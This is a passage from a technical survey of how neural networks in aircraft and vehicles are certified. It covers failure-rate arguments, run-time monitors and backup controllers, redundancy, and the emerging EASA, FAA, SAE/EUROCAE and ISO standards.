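The system examines twelve images of each sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign when the network misses seven or more. If each image has the same independent probability p of a miss, the probability of missing the sign is

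Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. This stays within the target as long as p is below about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten seems poor for a safety system, but with p at 0.1 the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows.

Pai also calculates how many test images are needed to show that the measured error rate is close to the true one. For at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the two rates differ by more than 0.012, a developer needs 26,393 independent images. Images of the same sign are not independent, so twelve of them count as fewer than twelve.

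He acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must later verify the component on realistic sequences without assuming independence. He also argues that a component meeting the requirements would meet the safety target by construction.

That argument fails for the requirement on single images. Suppose a detector recognises nine out of ten signs in every image of them but misses the tenth in all of its images. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, which meets the requirement, yet it misses 10% of signs, 500 times the target. The protection has to come from the requirement on whole signs, which Pai also includes. Verifying the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss, which is possible but would require a lot of taxiing.

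The method does not yet account for false detections, which Pai says makes the current requirements too optimistic. Stating each step explicitly is still useful because an assessor can see which assumption the requirements depend on most.

### Whether a network should have a failure rate

Aviation guidelines give conventional software an assurance level but no failure rate. ISO 26262 similarly has a usual target for random hardware failures at ASIL D, less than one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours, but sets no such figure for software. Giving a neural network a failure rate departs from this practice, and engineers disagree about whether to do it.

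One objection is that failure rates apply to random failures, while a network's errors are systematic. Pai answers that the randomness comes from the inputs, as explained earlier, and that a fault tree can use any probability. Zhao, Banks and colleagues acknowledge that failure probabilities are controversial for conventional software but consider them natural for machine learning, where arguments have to deal with uncertainty anyway.

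This answer is sound, but it makes the rate specific to a network in a particular environment, as the sign detector in snow showed. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions such as temperature, but engineers know most of the conditions that matter and can measure them. For a network, they may not know that a condition matters until someone looks at the errors.

A limit on the failure rate could also be used to justify leaving known errors in place. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of pedestrians, a detector that never triggers braking for them can still meet a limit of 1%. A reviewer who found a line of conventional code with that effect would insist on removing it. Separate limits for each group would help, as they do for snow, but only for groups that someone has listed.

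Those who favour rates point out that the alternative is to aim for no errors, which networks don't seem able to achieve. Bensalem and colleagues think that conventional software can be extremely reliable because it has a specification, but that a learned model is unlikely to reach that level. They add that failures in networks are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection. Two of those colleagues, Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, had been more hopeful in their 2020 work with Banks, which proposed that developers aim for a "possible perfect" network, with no errors except those that no training can remove.

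The remaining objection is that nobody can verify a very low failure rate by testing. Zhao, Banks and colleagues try to reduce the amount of testing by starting from the confidence already justified by good development. Where an assessor's opinion is incomplete, the method assumes the worst case consistent with it. Suppose the assessor of the detector that backs up a driver is 90% confident, before any road tests, that it misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000. To become 95% confident that it misses at most 1 in 100, the assessor needs only 83 encounters without a miss instead of about 300.

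The saving depends on the assessor starting out 90% confident. An assessor who starts out only 50% confident would need 326 encounters, more than with no prior opinion, because the method assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's opinion. The choice of what to count also matters. Zhao, Banks and colleagues suggest camera images as an example, but a camera that takes ten per second produces 300 in half a minute, and they may all show the same pedestrian.

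The method makes little practical difference for the driverless car. Even an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in a billion would need 83 million crossings without a miss to be 95% confident that it misses at most 1 in 100 million.

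## Monitors, backups and dissimilar networks around the component

No feasible road test can show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100 million. Engineers can instead try to build a system that does not need a detector that reliable. They surround the network with conventional parts that limit the harm a wrong output can cause, and put most of the certification effort into those parts.

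Safety standards base a component's assurance level on the harm its failure can do, so a network can have a lower level if another part reliably stops its errors. In ISO 26262, engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between an ASIL D monitor and a network developed under ordinary quality management, or between two ASIL B parts. ARP4754A is stricter. Where a failure would be catastrophic, one part may carry Level A alone, but the others may not fall below Level C. Both standards require the parts to be independent so that a single mistake cannot make them all fail, and most of the difficulty with networks comes from this requirement.

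### A monitor and a backup controller

For control tasks, the usual design is run-time assurance. Suppose a network controls the speed of a driverless airport bus. Ten times a second, the following happens:

1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. A monitor calculates where the bus would be a tenth of a second later if it obeyed, and whether the brakes could still stop it before the nearest obstacle.
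3. If they could, the monitor passes the command on. If not, a simple backup controller takes over and brakes.

Suppose the bus is moving at 10 metres per second, its brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, and the network's command would accelerate it at 2 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second, the bus would have covered 1.01 metres and reached 10.2 metres per second. It would then need another 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows the command only if the obstacle is more than about 11.4 metres away. At 11 metres, it blocks the command, and the backup controller, which needs 10 metres, still stops the bus in time.

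This argument does not depend on the network. Even if the network had random weights, the bus would not hit the obstacle, although it would be useless. The envelope proofs described earlier show before release that a network stays within safe limits, whereas a monitor enforces those limits in service. A monitor therefore also works for networks too large to verify. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the backup controller, the brakes and the distance sensor by the usual methods. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a critical industrial process in which the network's role is not critical, because fixed rules can limit its output or discard it.

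The design that switches to a backup controller is called Simplex. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the standards body ASTM based the first standard on run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft on this design. The paper also describes a variant in which the backup controller can itself be a network. The backup proposes a path to a safe state, and the vehicle may use that path only if it passes the monitor's check. If the backup fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

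*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. One of its examples is Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground. It intervenes only after a pilot would have acted, so it rarely interferes with the pilot's flying. But Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the controller it guards against is the human pilot.

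*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one of two aircraft in formation. A monitor limits what the network can do by enforcing collision avoidance and a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. The plan also calls for a safety pilot, extra room for recovery, and separate tests of the monitor with a scripted controller in place of the network. These precautions are sensible for a first test, but with them in place, a successful flight would not show that the monitor is enough by itself.

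### A table of the network's known errors

For a few tasks, a complete list of right answers exists, so engineers can correct a network's errors one by one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified relatives of ACAS Xu: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They train networks to reproduce the systems' tables, run them on every entry, and list each input where a network's advice differs from the table, along with the right advice.

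In service, the software rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest table entry and checks whether that entry is in the list of errors. The pilot gets the stored advice if it is, and the network's advice otherwise. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every entry, however bad the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
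| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error lists | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that ACAS X would need as a table. (A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.) This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than ACAS X. For example, HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the right advice, with one byte per entry, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists would be smaller than the safety nets and give exactly the same advice.

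The networks may be more useful at full scale. The paper estimates that a complete ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, which would make even a plain list very large. It also estimates that a more compact file format would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. The size of the error list depends on how many errors the networks would make on the full system, which the experiments do not show.

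The guarantee also covers only the table entries. HCAS lists angles 9 degrees apart, so it treats an aircraft 4 degrees to the right as straight ahead. At a range of 21,000 feet, that aircraft is almost 1,500 feet to the side. The original tables interpolate between entries. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu verified whole regions between the entries, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to conflict.

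A sign detector cannot have a safety net of this kind, because no table gives the right answer for every image.

### Checking that the input is familiar

For camera images, engineers can at least check that the network is working under the conditions for which they have evidence. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three such monitors on a network that finds the runway during landing:

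- The first checks the operational design domain. It takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects the image if a value is out of range, for example if the aircraft is banking by more than 10 degrees.
- The second measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects images that are more extreme than nearly all the training images.
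- The third runs after the network and compares its internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

The first monitor consists of simple rules, so engineers can verify it like any other software. The test used 2,212 synthetic images. The first two columns of figures in the table are shares of all images. The last column, calculated from the published results, is the error rate among the images that the monitor accepts.

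| Monitor | Wrong outputs let through | Right outputs rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stop about half of the wrong outputs, but largely because they reject 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have let through wrong outputs for 12.0% of images, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5%.

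The result is a slightly unfair measure of the first monitor, which is meant to keep the network within its stated conditions, not to find errors. An output can be correct outside those conditions, but the safety case doesn't cover it. The network was also very small, and the test counted a detection as correct only if its box closely matched the runway. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

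The second monitor handled deliberately degraded images far better. In the thickest artificial fog, it reduced the wrong outputs let through from 29.3% to 1.2%, but it rejected about 95% of all images. That is acceptable if fog lies outside the domain. But a medium "frosted" blur barely affected the four properties, and wrong outputs still got through for 32.7% of the images, compared with 38.6% without a monitor.

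Monitors of a network's internal values can miss unfamiliar images because of feature collapse. The network produces nearly the same internal values for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one, so the monitor detects nothing unusual. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) lists feature collapse among the problems to address at run time.

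### Asking the network about altered copies

Another approach is to test each output as the network produces it. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor meant to catch images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong label. Small random changes to such an image tend to change its label. The monitor therefore makes 1,000 randomly changed copies of each image, runs the network on all of them, and counts how many get the same label as the original. If the count is above a threshold, the system accepts the label. Otherwise, it passes the image to a human expert. The threshold and the size of the changes depend on the label.

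Katz and colleagues tested the monitor with two networks, VGG16 and Resnet, that sort small pictures into ten classes. With Resnet, the monitor caught between 88% and 99% of the altered pictures, depending on the class, while an older method caught between 43% and 57%. It accepted 99% of the genuine frog pictures but only 51% of the genuine cat pictures, so an expert would have to check about half of the genuine cat pictures. They state that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards.

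The test provides little evidence about ordinary errors, because the researchers first removed all the pictures that the networks mislabelled without any attack. An ordinary error can be very stable. For example, the aircraft detector mentioned earlier would probably mistake every slightly altered copy of a traffic cone picture for a helicopter. Running a network 1,000 extra times took less than 0.003 seconds per picture in the test, but the pictures were tiny. The method would need far fewer copies to be practical for an aircraft camera whose network already needs trillions of operations per second.

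### Two networks that check each other

If one network cannot judge its own output, a second one might. The airport-sign recogniser works this way, with a conventional monitor that rejects results on which its two networks disagree. The dangerous case is the one in which both are wrong in the same way. Its probability cannot exceed the probability that both are wrong, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives in this form:

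P(both wrong) = p₁ · p₂ + covariance

Here p₁ and p₂ are the networks' error rates, and the covariance measures how far their errors tend to occur together. Suppose that each network is wrong in 1 case in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the covariance is zero and

P(both wrong) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that the errors have a correlation of 0.1. For equal error rates p, the covariance is the correlation times p(1 − p), so

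P(both wrong) = 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000101

or about one in 10,000, which is about 100 times higher. A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but it means that when the first network is wrong, the second is wrong about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. To keep the joint rate below two in a million, the correlation has to stay below about 0.001.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) likewise finds that redundant networks can ease the testing problem for driverless cars only if the correlation between their errors is extremely low. It is likely to be higher, because poor light affects every network that uses a camera and developers often train on similar data. Most classifiers also can't answer "don't know", as *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* points out, so redundant classifiers have to choose a label even when the image shows too little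 to support one.

A system's design can strongly affect how many faults a comparison of its components will expose. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) examined systems whose components read the same clinical photograph. In one configuration, both components were wrong and agreed in 71% of the faulty cases, so a comparison could expose at most 29% of them. In another, it could expose up to 57%. The two configurations were almost equally accurate on clean images, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the difference.

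Developers can try to lower the correlation between the networks' errors by giving the networks different designs and training data, but *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes estimating how far this prevents common errors as a challenge. For object detectors, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a score based on the share of errors common to all the detectors. A score measured on test images still depends on whether those images include the hard cases. A different kind of sensor probably helps more than a different network, since radar, for example, does not need street lighting.

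### A missed pedestrian leaves nothing to check

The bus monitor worked because checking a command is much easier than choosing one. The check used only a speed, a distance and a formula, but it depended on having the correct position of the nearest obstacle. If that position comes from a network that has missed a pedestrian, the monitor will calculate correctly and still let the bus hit the pedestrian.

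Checking the network's view of the road is harder. When the network reports an object that isn't there, the monitor can examine that location, for example with radar. But a missed pedestrian may leave no candidate detection, as *TRIM* (2026) notes, and so no confidence score to check. The monitor would then have to detect the pedestrian on its own, which is the task engineers needed the network for. According to Dario and colleagues, computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep networks.

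The monitors that do best at this are therefore networks themselves. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained one to predict when a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal values with the output of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image when the two do not match. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, up from 64.3% without the monitor. Three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images reached only about 65%, because most of the missed people were in ordinary images.

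That is a real improvement, but the detector still missed about 15% of the people in images the monitor had accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Engineers would also have to certify the monitor, which has all the problems of the detector. If the monitor is to justify a lower level for the detector, it must meet a stricter level itself.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a simpler monitor that can catch some misses by tracking objects from image to image. In one test, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking at close range had vanished without leaving the area. Overall, it flagged over 93% of the failures and missed two, which implies a total of about 30. With so few cases, the true share of missed failures could be almost 20%. The method also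 needs the network to have detected the pedestrian at least once, so it can't help when the network misses someone who has just stepped out from behind a van.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by solving an easier one. A car can brake for a solid object in its path without identifying whether the object is a person, and radar or a laser scanner can often detect the object without a neural network. The drawback is that the car brakes more often for harmless things such as steam or a plastic bag.

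### After the alarm

All these designs need a safe fallback when a check fails. In the EASA and Daedalean ratings from the previous section, an announced loss of traffic detection is only a minor failure if a pilot can look out of the window. For an aircraft that flies itself, even an announced loss is hazardous when another aircraft is a threat, because nobody can take over the search.

A landing aircraft can usually break off and try again, but its fuel limits how many times. A car can stop, though stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. The hazard analysis therefore has to cover the fallback too, including how often false alarms will trigger it. At ten images per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 5% of good images will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays its response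 when a pedestrian may be only half a second away.

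## What new standards ask of trained components

A monitor can make up for a weak network only where something simpler can check the network's output. Where no such check exists, as in finding pedestrians, authorities need evidence about the network itself. Standards bodies in several industries have settled on much the same way of getting it. They keep the hazard analysis of the whole system and the existing rules for ordinary code, but they use learning assurance for the step between the two, where engineers would normally trace each requirement to lines of code.

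EASA's definition of learning assurance, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, calls for planned actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". These errors include incorrect labels and the accidental use of test images in training. The finished network may still give wrong answers, as long as it reaches a specified level of performance. In its first guidance, EASA argued that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. It said the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will perform well enough on data it has never seen.

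### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. A joint report by EASA and Daedalean extended this to a W. In the draft aviation standard's version, engineers train and check a model in the first V, then turn it into a program on the aircraft's computer and check that program in the second.

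The machine-learning constituent goes through the W as a unit, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the aircraft braking system, it would be much the same component that Pai analysed, with the code before and after the network included. The matches in the last column are approximate.

| Stage | Evidence for a sign detector | Older requirement it stands in for |
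|---|---|---|
| System safety | Severity ratings, an assurance level and safety requirements | None, since the hazard analysis stays |
| Requirements for the constituent | Reviewed requirements on missed signs, false alarms and operating conditions | High-level software requirements |
| Data management | Records showing that the images cover the conditions and carry the right labels | Low-level requirements |
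| Model design | A record of the network's design, training settings and tools | Software design and coding |
| Model verification | Results on images kept out of training, and on slightly altered images | Requirements-based tests and structural coverage |
| Implementation | A precise description of the trained model, and code that traces to it | None, since DO-178C applies |
| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Tests showing that the program performs as the trained model did | None, but the comparison with the trained model is new |

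Mistakes in the data limit what developers can demonstrate at every later stage. If 0.5% of the labels in the test set are wrong, a perfect network would appear to have a 0.5% error rate, while one that had learned the labellers' mistakes would appear more accurate than it is. EASA therefore wants developers to write down requirements for completeness and labelling accuracy, then verify the data against them.

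Developers have to qualify their training tools only if they want credit for them, meaning that they use the tools' quality to argue for the network's quality. EASA prefers developers to rely on the tools as little as possible and to present evidence about the frozen model. Developers who do this don't have to show that a second training run would produce the same weights.

In the first V, no document specifies what any weight should be. In the second V, as Valot and colleagues describe it, the software team receives the constituent's requirements as high-level requirements under DO-178C, with a full description of the trained model. If that description gives a weight as 0.37, a reviewer can check that the file on the aircraft contains 0.37. The software team can therefore meet its traceability objectives in the ordinary way, but it can trace the weights only as far back as the description,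 so any evidence that 0.37 was a good value has to come from the first V.

### Bounding errors on unseen images

LM-04, one of EASA's objectives for model verification, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform in operation than in development. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, including measures of the network's complexity. The bounds obtained from tests and from theory differ greatly in strength.

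Take the test first. If a network has an error rate of r on n independent test images that played no part in its training, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

r + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 100 errors in 10,000 images, the second term is about 0.012, so the true error rate is at most 2.2%. A calculation tailored to rare errors lowers this bound to about 1.2%.

A bound based on the training images has to allow for the fact that training picked the network because it did well on them. If training could have picked any of N networks, the bound becomes

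r + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

where r is now the error rate on the training images. A network with a million 32-bit weights is one of up to 2 to the power of 32 million, which makes ln N about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the second term is about 10.5. The bound then says that the error rate is at most 1,050%, which is true of every network. Bringing the term down to 0.01 would take about 111 billion images.

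Researchers have found much tighter bounds for particular networks, and MLEAP, an EASA research project, is looking for practical ways to meet the objective. For now, assurance depends mostly on the test set, and the bound it provides holds only for the mix of images tested.

### What the draft aviation standard covers

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been turning the W-shaped process into a standard since 2019. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. It covers aircraft with and without a crew, as well as ground systems for air traffic management. According to the slides that SAE International and EUROCAE presented to the FAA in August 2025, based on the seventh draft, the first issue has three main limits:

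- Developers may use only supervised learning, so every training example needs a right answer.
- The model may not learn in service.
- The standard cannot be used if the safety analysis assigns the component a level above DAL C, or above the corresponding levels for ground systems.

The committee set the third limit because the technology is new and a cap keeps its uncertainties away from the most dangerous functions. The committee also bars learning in service to limit risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee did not agree on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA independently decided not to accept networks at those levels for now, because operational experience is limited and there are no accepted assurance techniques.

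The limit is also roughly the highest level that testing can support. Level C applies to failures rated major, for which the usual aviation target is one in 10⁵ flight hours. By the earlier calculation, a fleet can accumulate enough failure-free hours to support that target, but the Level B target requires a hundred times as many.

The DAL C cap is less strict than it sounds, though, because it limits the assurance level and only indirectly the harm. A catastrophic failure leads to Level A on a large passenger aircraft, but may require only Level C under the less demanding rules for many small aeroplanes, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In that case, the draft would allow a network whose failure could kill everyone on board. ARP4754A's rule on independent parts would also let a Level C network contribute to a critical function alongside a conventional Level A part.

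The standard, ED-324, is late. The slides gave a target publication date of June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report later gave the third quarter. In October 2026, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The delay is probably due in part to the number of objections. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a public consultation in August that brought many more. The committee plans separate reports on human factors, information security and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

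### Safety as performance

The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers set a limit on how often the component may be wrong, and it counts as safe enough if it stays within that limit. The slides also say that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

These two statements are consistent only if "correct" has changed its meaning. If the requirement allows a sign detector to miss 10% of images and it misses 6%, the detector is correct under the draft. Each miss is an accepted error that nobody has to explain or remove. In a conventional program, the developer would have to fix the cause of each wrong answer or record it in an open problem report, a list of known faults in the released software.

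An assessor can check a stated threshold, but the safety argument then depends almost entirely on it. A detector can meet a threshold and still be dangerous, as Pai's limit for single images showed, so it is too strong to call performance "synonymous" with safety. Performance amounts to safety only when the hazard analysis has identified the right quantity to measure and broken it down by the conditions that matter.

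The committee's draft covers the development process as well as performance. The number and rigour of the process objectives depend on how much harm the system could do.

### EASA's proposals and their legal status

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example by reading airport signs aloud. A Level 2 system works with a person as part of a team. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be remote or not involved during the operation. These levels are separate from assurance levels, so a Level 1 system may still need DAL C.

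EASA first published its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA says in the foreword that the paper is not "definitive or detailed guidance". The paper becomes relevant to an applicant when EASA cites it in a certification review item, a document that sets out how a project will deal with a question the rules leave open.

The paper's approach to the properties discussed in earlier sections is fairly practical:

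- For repeatable behaviour, the developer must put the inference model under configuration control and run it on the platform that was validated. Any change to that platform requires an analysis of which evidence is still good.
- For stability, the developer must show that small changes or noise in the input do not upset the output, and examine adverse conditions as well.
- For explanation, the system must give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how it produces its results.

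Explanations of a model's behavior must serve two audiences. Engineers and assessors need to be able to investigate why the model behaves as it does, while a pilot needs enough information in time to decide what to do. For a sign detector, engineers and assessors might use heat maps of its errors, while the pilot might see a camera image with a box around the sign.

In November 2025, EASA began turning this work into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Its stated aim is to provide detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data. The NPA refers to the draft of ED-324, which EASA hopes to accept as one way of complying, so the agency has worried about the standard's timetable.

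An NPA is a non-binding proposal. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to fit the general specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts the proposals, applicants negotiate project by project.

EASA (2026) has released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. It extends the paper to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that work with explicit rules and facts). Issue 3 has no more legal force than Issue 2. It also goes well beyond what EASA will approve, since it discusses aircraft with nobody at the controls while applicants still cannot get a Level B network accepted.

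Britain has adopted much of this framework. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, judged that the existing rules for small aeroplanes do not deal adequately with machine learning, and drew up a special condition based on EASA's ideas. A special condition adds requirements for a particular product where the general rules are inadequate.

### The FAA wants evidence about the finished model

The FAA started later and has taken the opposite approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and leaves detailed requirements to individual projects. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA wants applicants to use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate, to begin with functions of low criticality, and to treat a model's designers as responsible for what it does. Applicants also have to show that the model's decisions trace to requirements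 and that people can understand or oversee them.

Where the existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance in an issue paper, the American counterpart of the certification review item. The roadmap supports industry standards, but the FAA thinks the draft of ARP6983 concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft.

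In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics on which it expects applicants to set requirements. Suppose a network recommends a cruising altitude to save fuel:

| Characteristic | Question for the altitude network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How close are its answers to the right ones in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside its operating conditions, and what outside them? |
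| Expected error | How far off will it be, on average, on new flights? |
| Confidence | How sure are the engineers of that figure? |
| Sensitivity | Does the recommendation jump by 4,000 feet if the wind changes by one knot? |
| Completeness of data | Do the data cover every valid combination of weight, wind and temperature? |

The complaint is partly justified. In the training experiments described earlier, the same process produced networks whose performance on pictures of camels differed widely. This is less of a problem for conventional software, because a reviewer can compare the code with the requirement. But evaluating the finished model cannot entirely replace process objectives, because a test is only as good as its data, and the draft's objectives for data are process objectives. The two approaches could probably coexist in one application, but a manufacturer might have to prepare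 different evidence for each authority. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a 2026 research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Cars and general industry

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers insufficient performance. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the data, train and test the model, and monitor it after release. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The steps resemble the first V of aviation's W-shaped process, but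 car makers work with a broader argument instead of a list of objectives.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, applies to functional safety in general. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. A decision tree with ten branches, which an engineer can read like any other code, would probably qualify.
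- Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can name the properties it needs and find methods that achieve them. A frozen sign detector with a monitor is a plausible candidate.
- Class III covers technology for which nobody can yet identify such properties and methods.

The report combines the class with how a system uses the technology. Uses range from AI that makes safety decisions automatically to AI that designers have separated so that it cannot affect safety. In between, the AI helps engineers develop the system or influences a safety function only indirectly. The same network can therefore need very different evidence in different uses, much as it can have different assurance levels in aircraft.

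The boundary between Class II and Class III is a matter of judgement. Two assessors who disagree about whether robustness tests are good enough will put the same network into different classes, and they cannot use the report to settle the dispute. ISO and IEC have been developing a specification to turn these ideas into requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. The second edition, from 2010, mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against using it for this at SIL 2 and above.

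### What authorities have approved

Medicine has by far the most approvals. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use machine learning, most of which help doctors read medical images. Despite their number, these approvals are a limited precedent, because a doctor usually sees the same image as the network, and the FDA reviews the device for its intended use without assigning the network anything like a DAL.

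The clearest agreement in aviation on how to get a network approved covers a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising levels to pilots. It uses a compact network, of the kind in the table above, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function has DAL D because pilots can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules for several types of equipment. The product itself still has to get approval by this method.

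Collins also chose an easy case. The slower algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any combination of inputs, so engineers can generate as much test data as they want without human labels. No such algorithm exists for finding an aircraft in a camera image.

Daedalean's traffic detector uses a camera and a neural network to detect other aircraft and warn the pilot. AIN (2025) reported that the company is seeking approval at DAL C for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. EASA and the FAA are examining them in parallel. Cima and colleagues rated the unnoticed loss of such a warning while another aircraft is a threat as hazardous, which would normally mean DAL B. The lighter rules for small aircraft may help to explain the lower level.

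Daedalean applied for approval in December 2021, and by April 2022 the FAA had written an issue paper and EASA a certification review item. The company then expected to finish the process in 2023 and to follow in 2024 with a Level B system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Warwick later reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that PilotEye's approval was expected in late 2024 or early 2025. When the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote about PilotEye in October 2025, no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

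## Should unmet requirements disqualify a network? The argument premise by premise

Aviation's lack of approvals might only mean that the first applications are slow. But some engineers think authorities should refuse networks, at least for the more dangerous functions. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers may use a component at a given assurance level only if the evidence required at that level exists.
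2. A network cannot supply that evidence.
3. No substitute gives equal confidence.
4. Therefore, developers may not use a network at that level.

Authorities accept substitutes for the listed evidence, so premise 1 is true only if it means that a component needs either that evidence or something that gives equal confidence. The argument then depends mostly on premise 3, which would be unnecessary if only the listed evidence were acceptable.

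### Are the requirements ends or means?

A requirement is a means if engineers can state its purpose separately and might achieve that purpose some other way. ISO 26262, for example, has a rule against using one variable name for several things. If a programmer stores a temperature in the variable t and later reuses t to store a time, a reviewer may confuse the two and overlook a bug. The rule is meant to keep code clear, and a trained model has no variable names to confuse. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) use this example to argue that the standard should state the intent of each technique and accept any mature method that achieves it.

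European aviation rules already allow a developer to propose another route to an equivalent level of safety. The difficulty is knowing what the other route has to achieve, since DO-178C mostly doesn't record the reasons for its objectives. The FAA tried to fill this gap with the Overarching Properties, which Tambon and colleagues describe as an alternative to DO-178C that might suit machine learning better. There are three:

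- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what people actually want.
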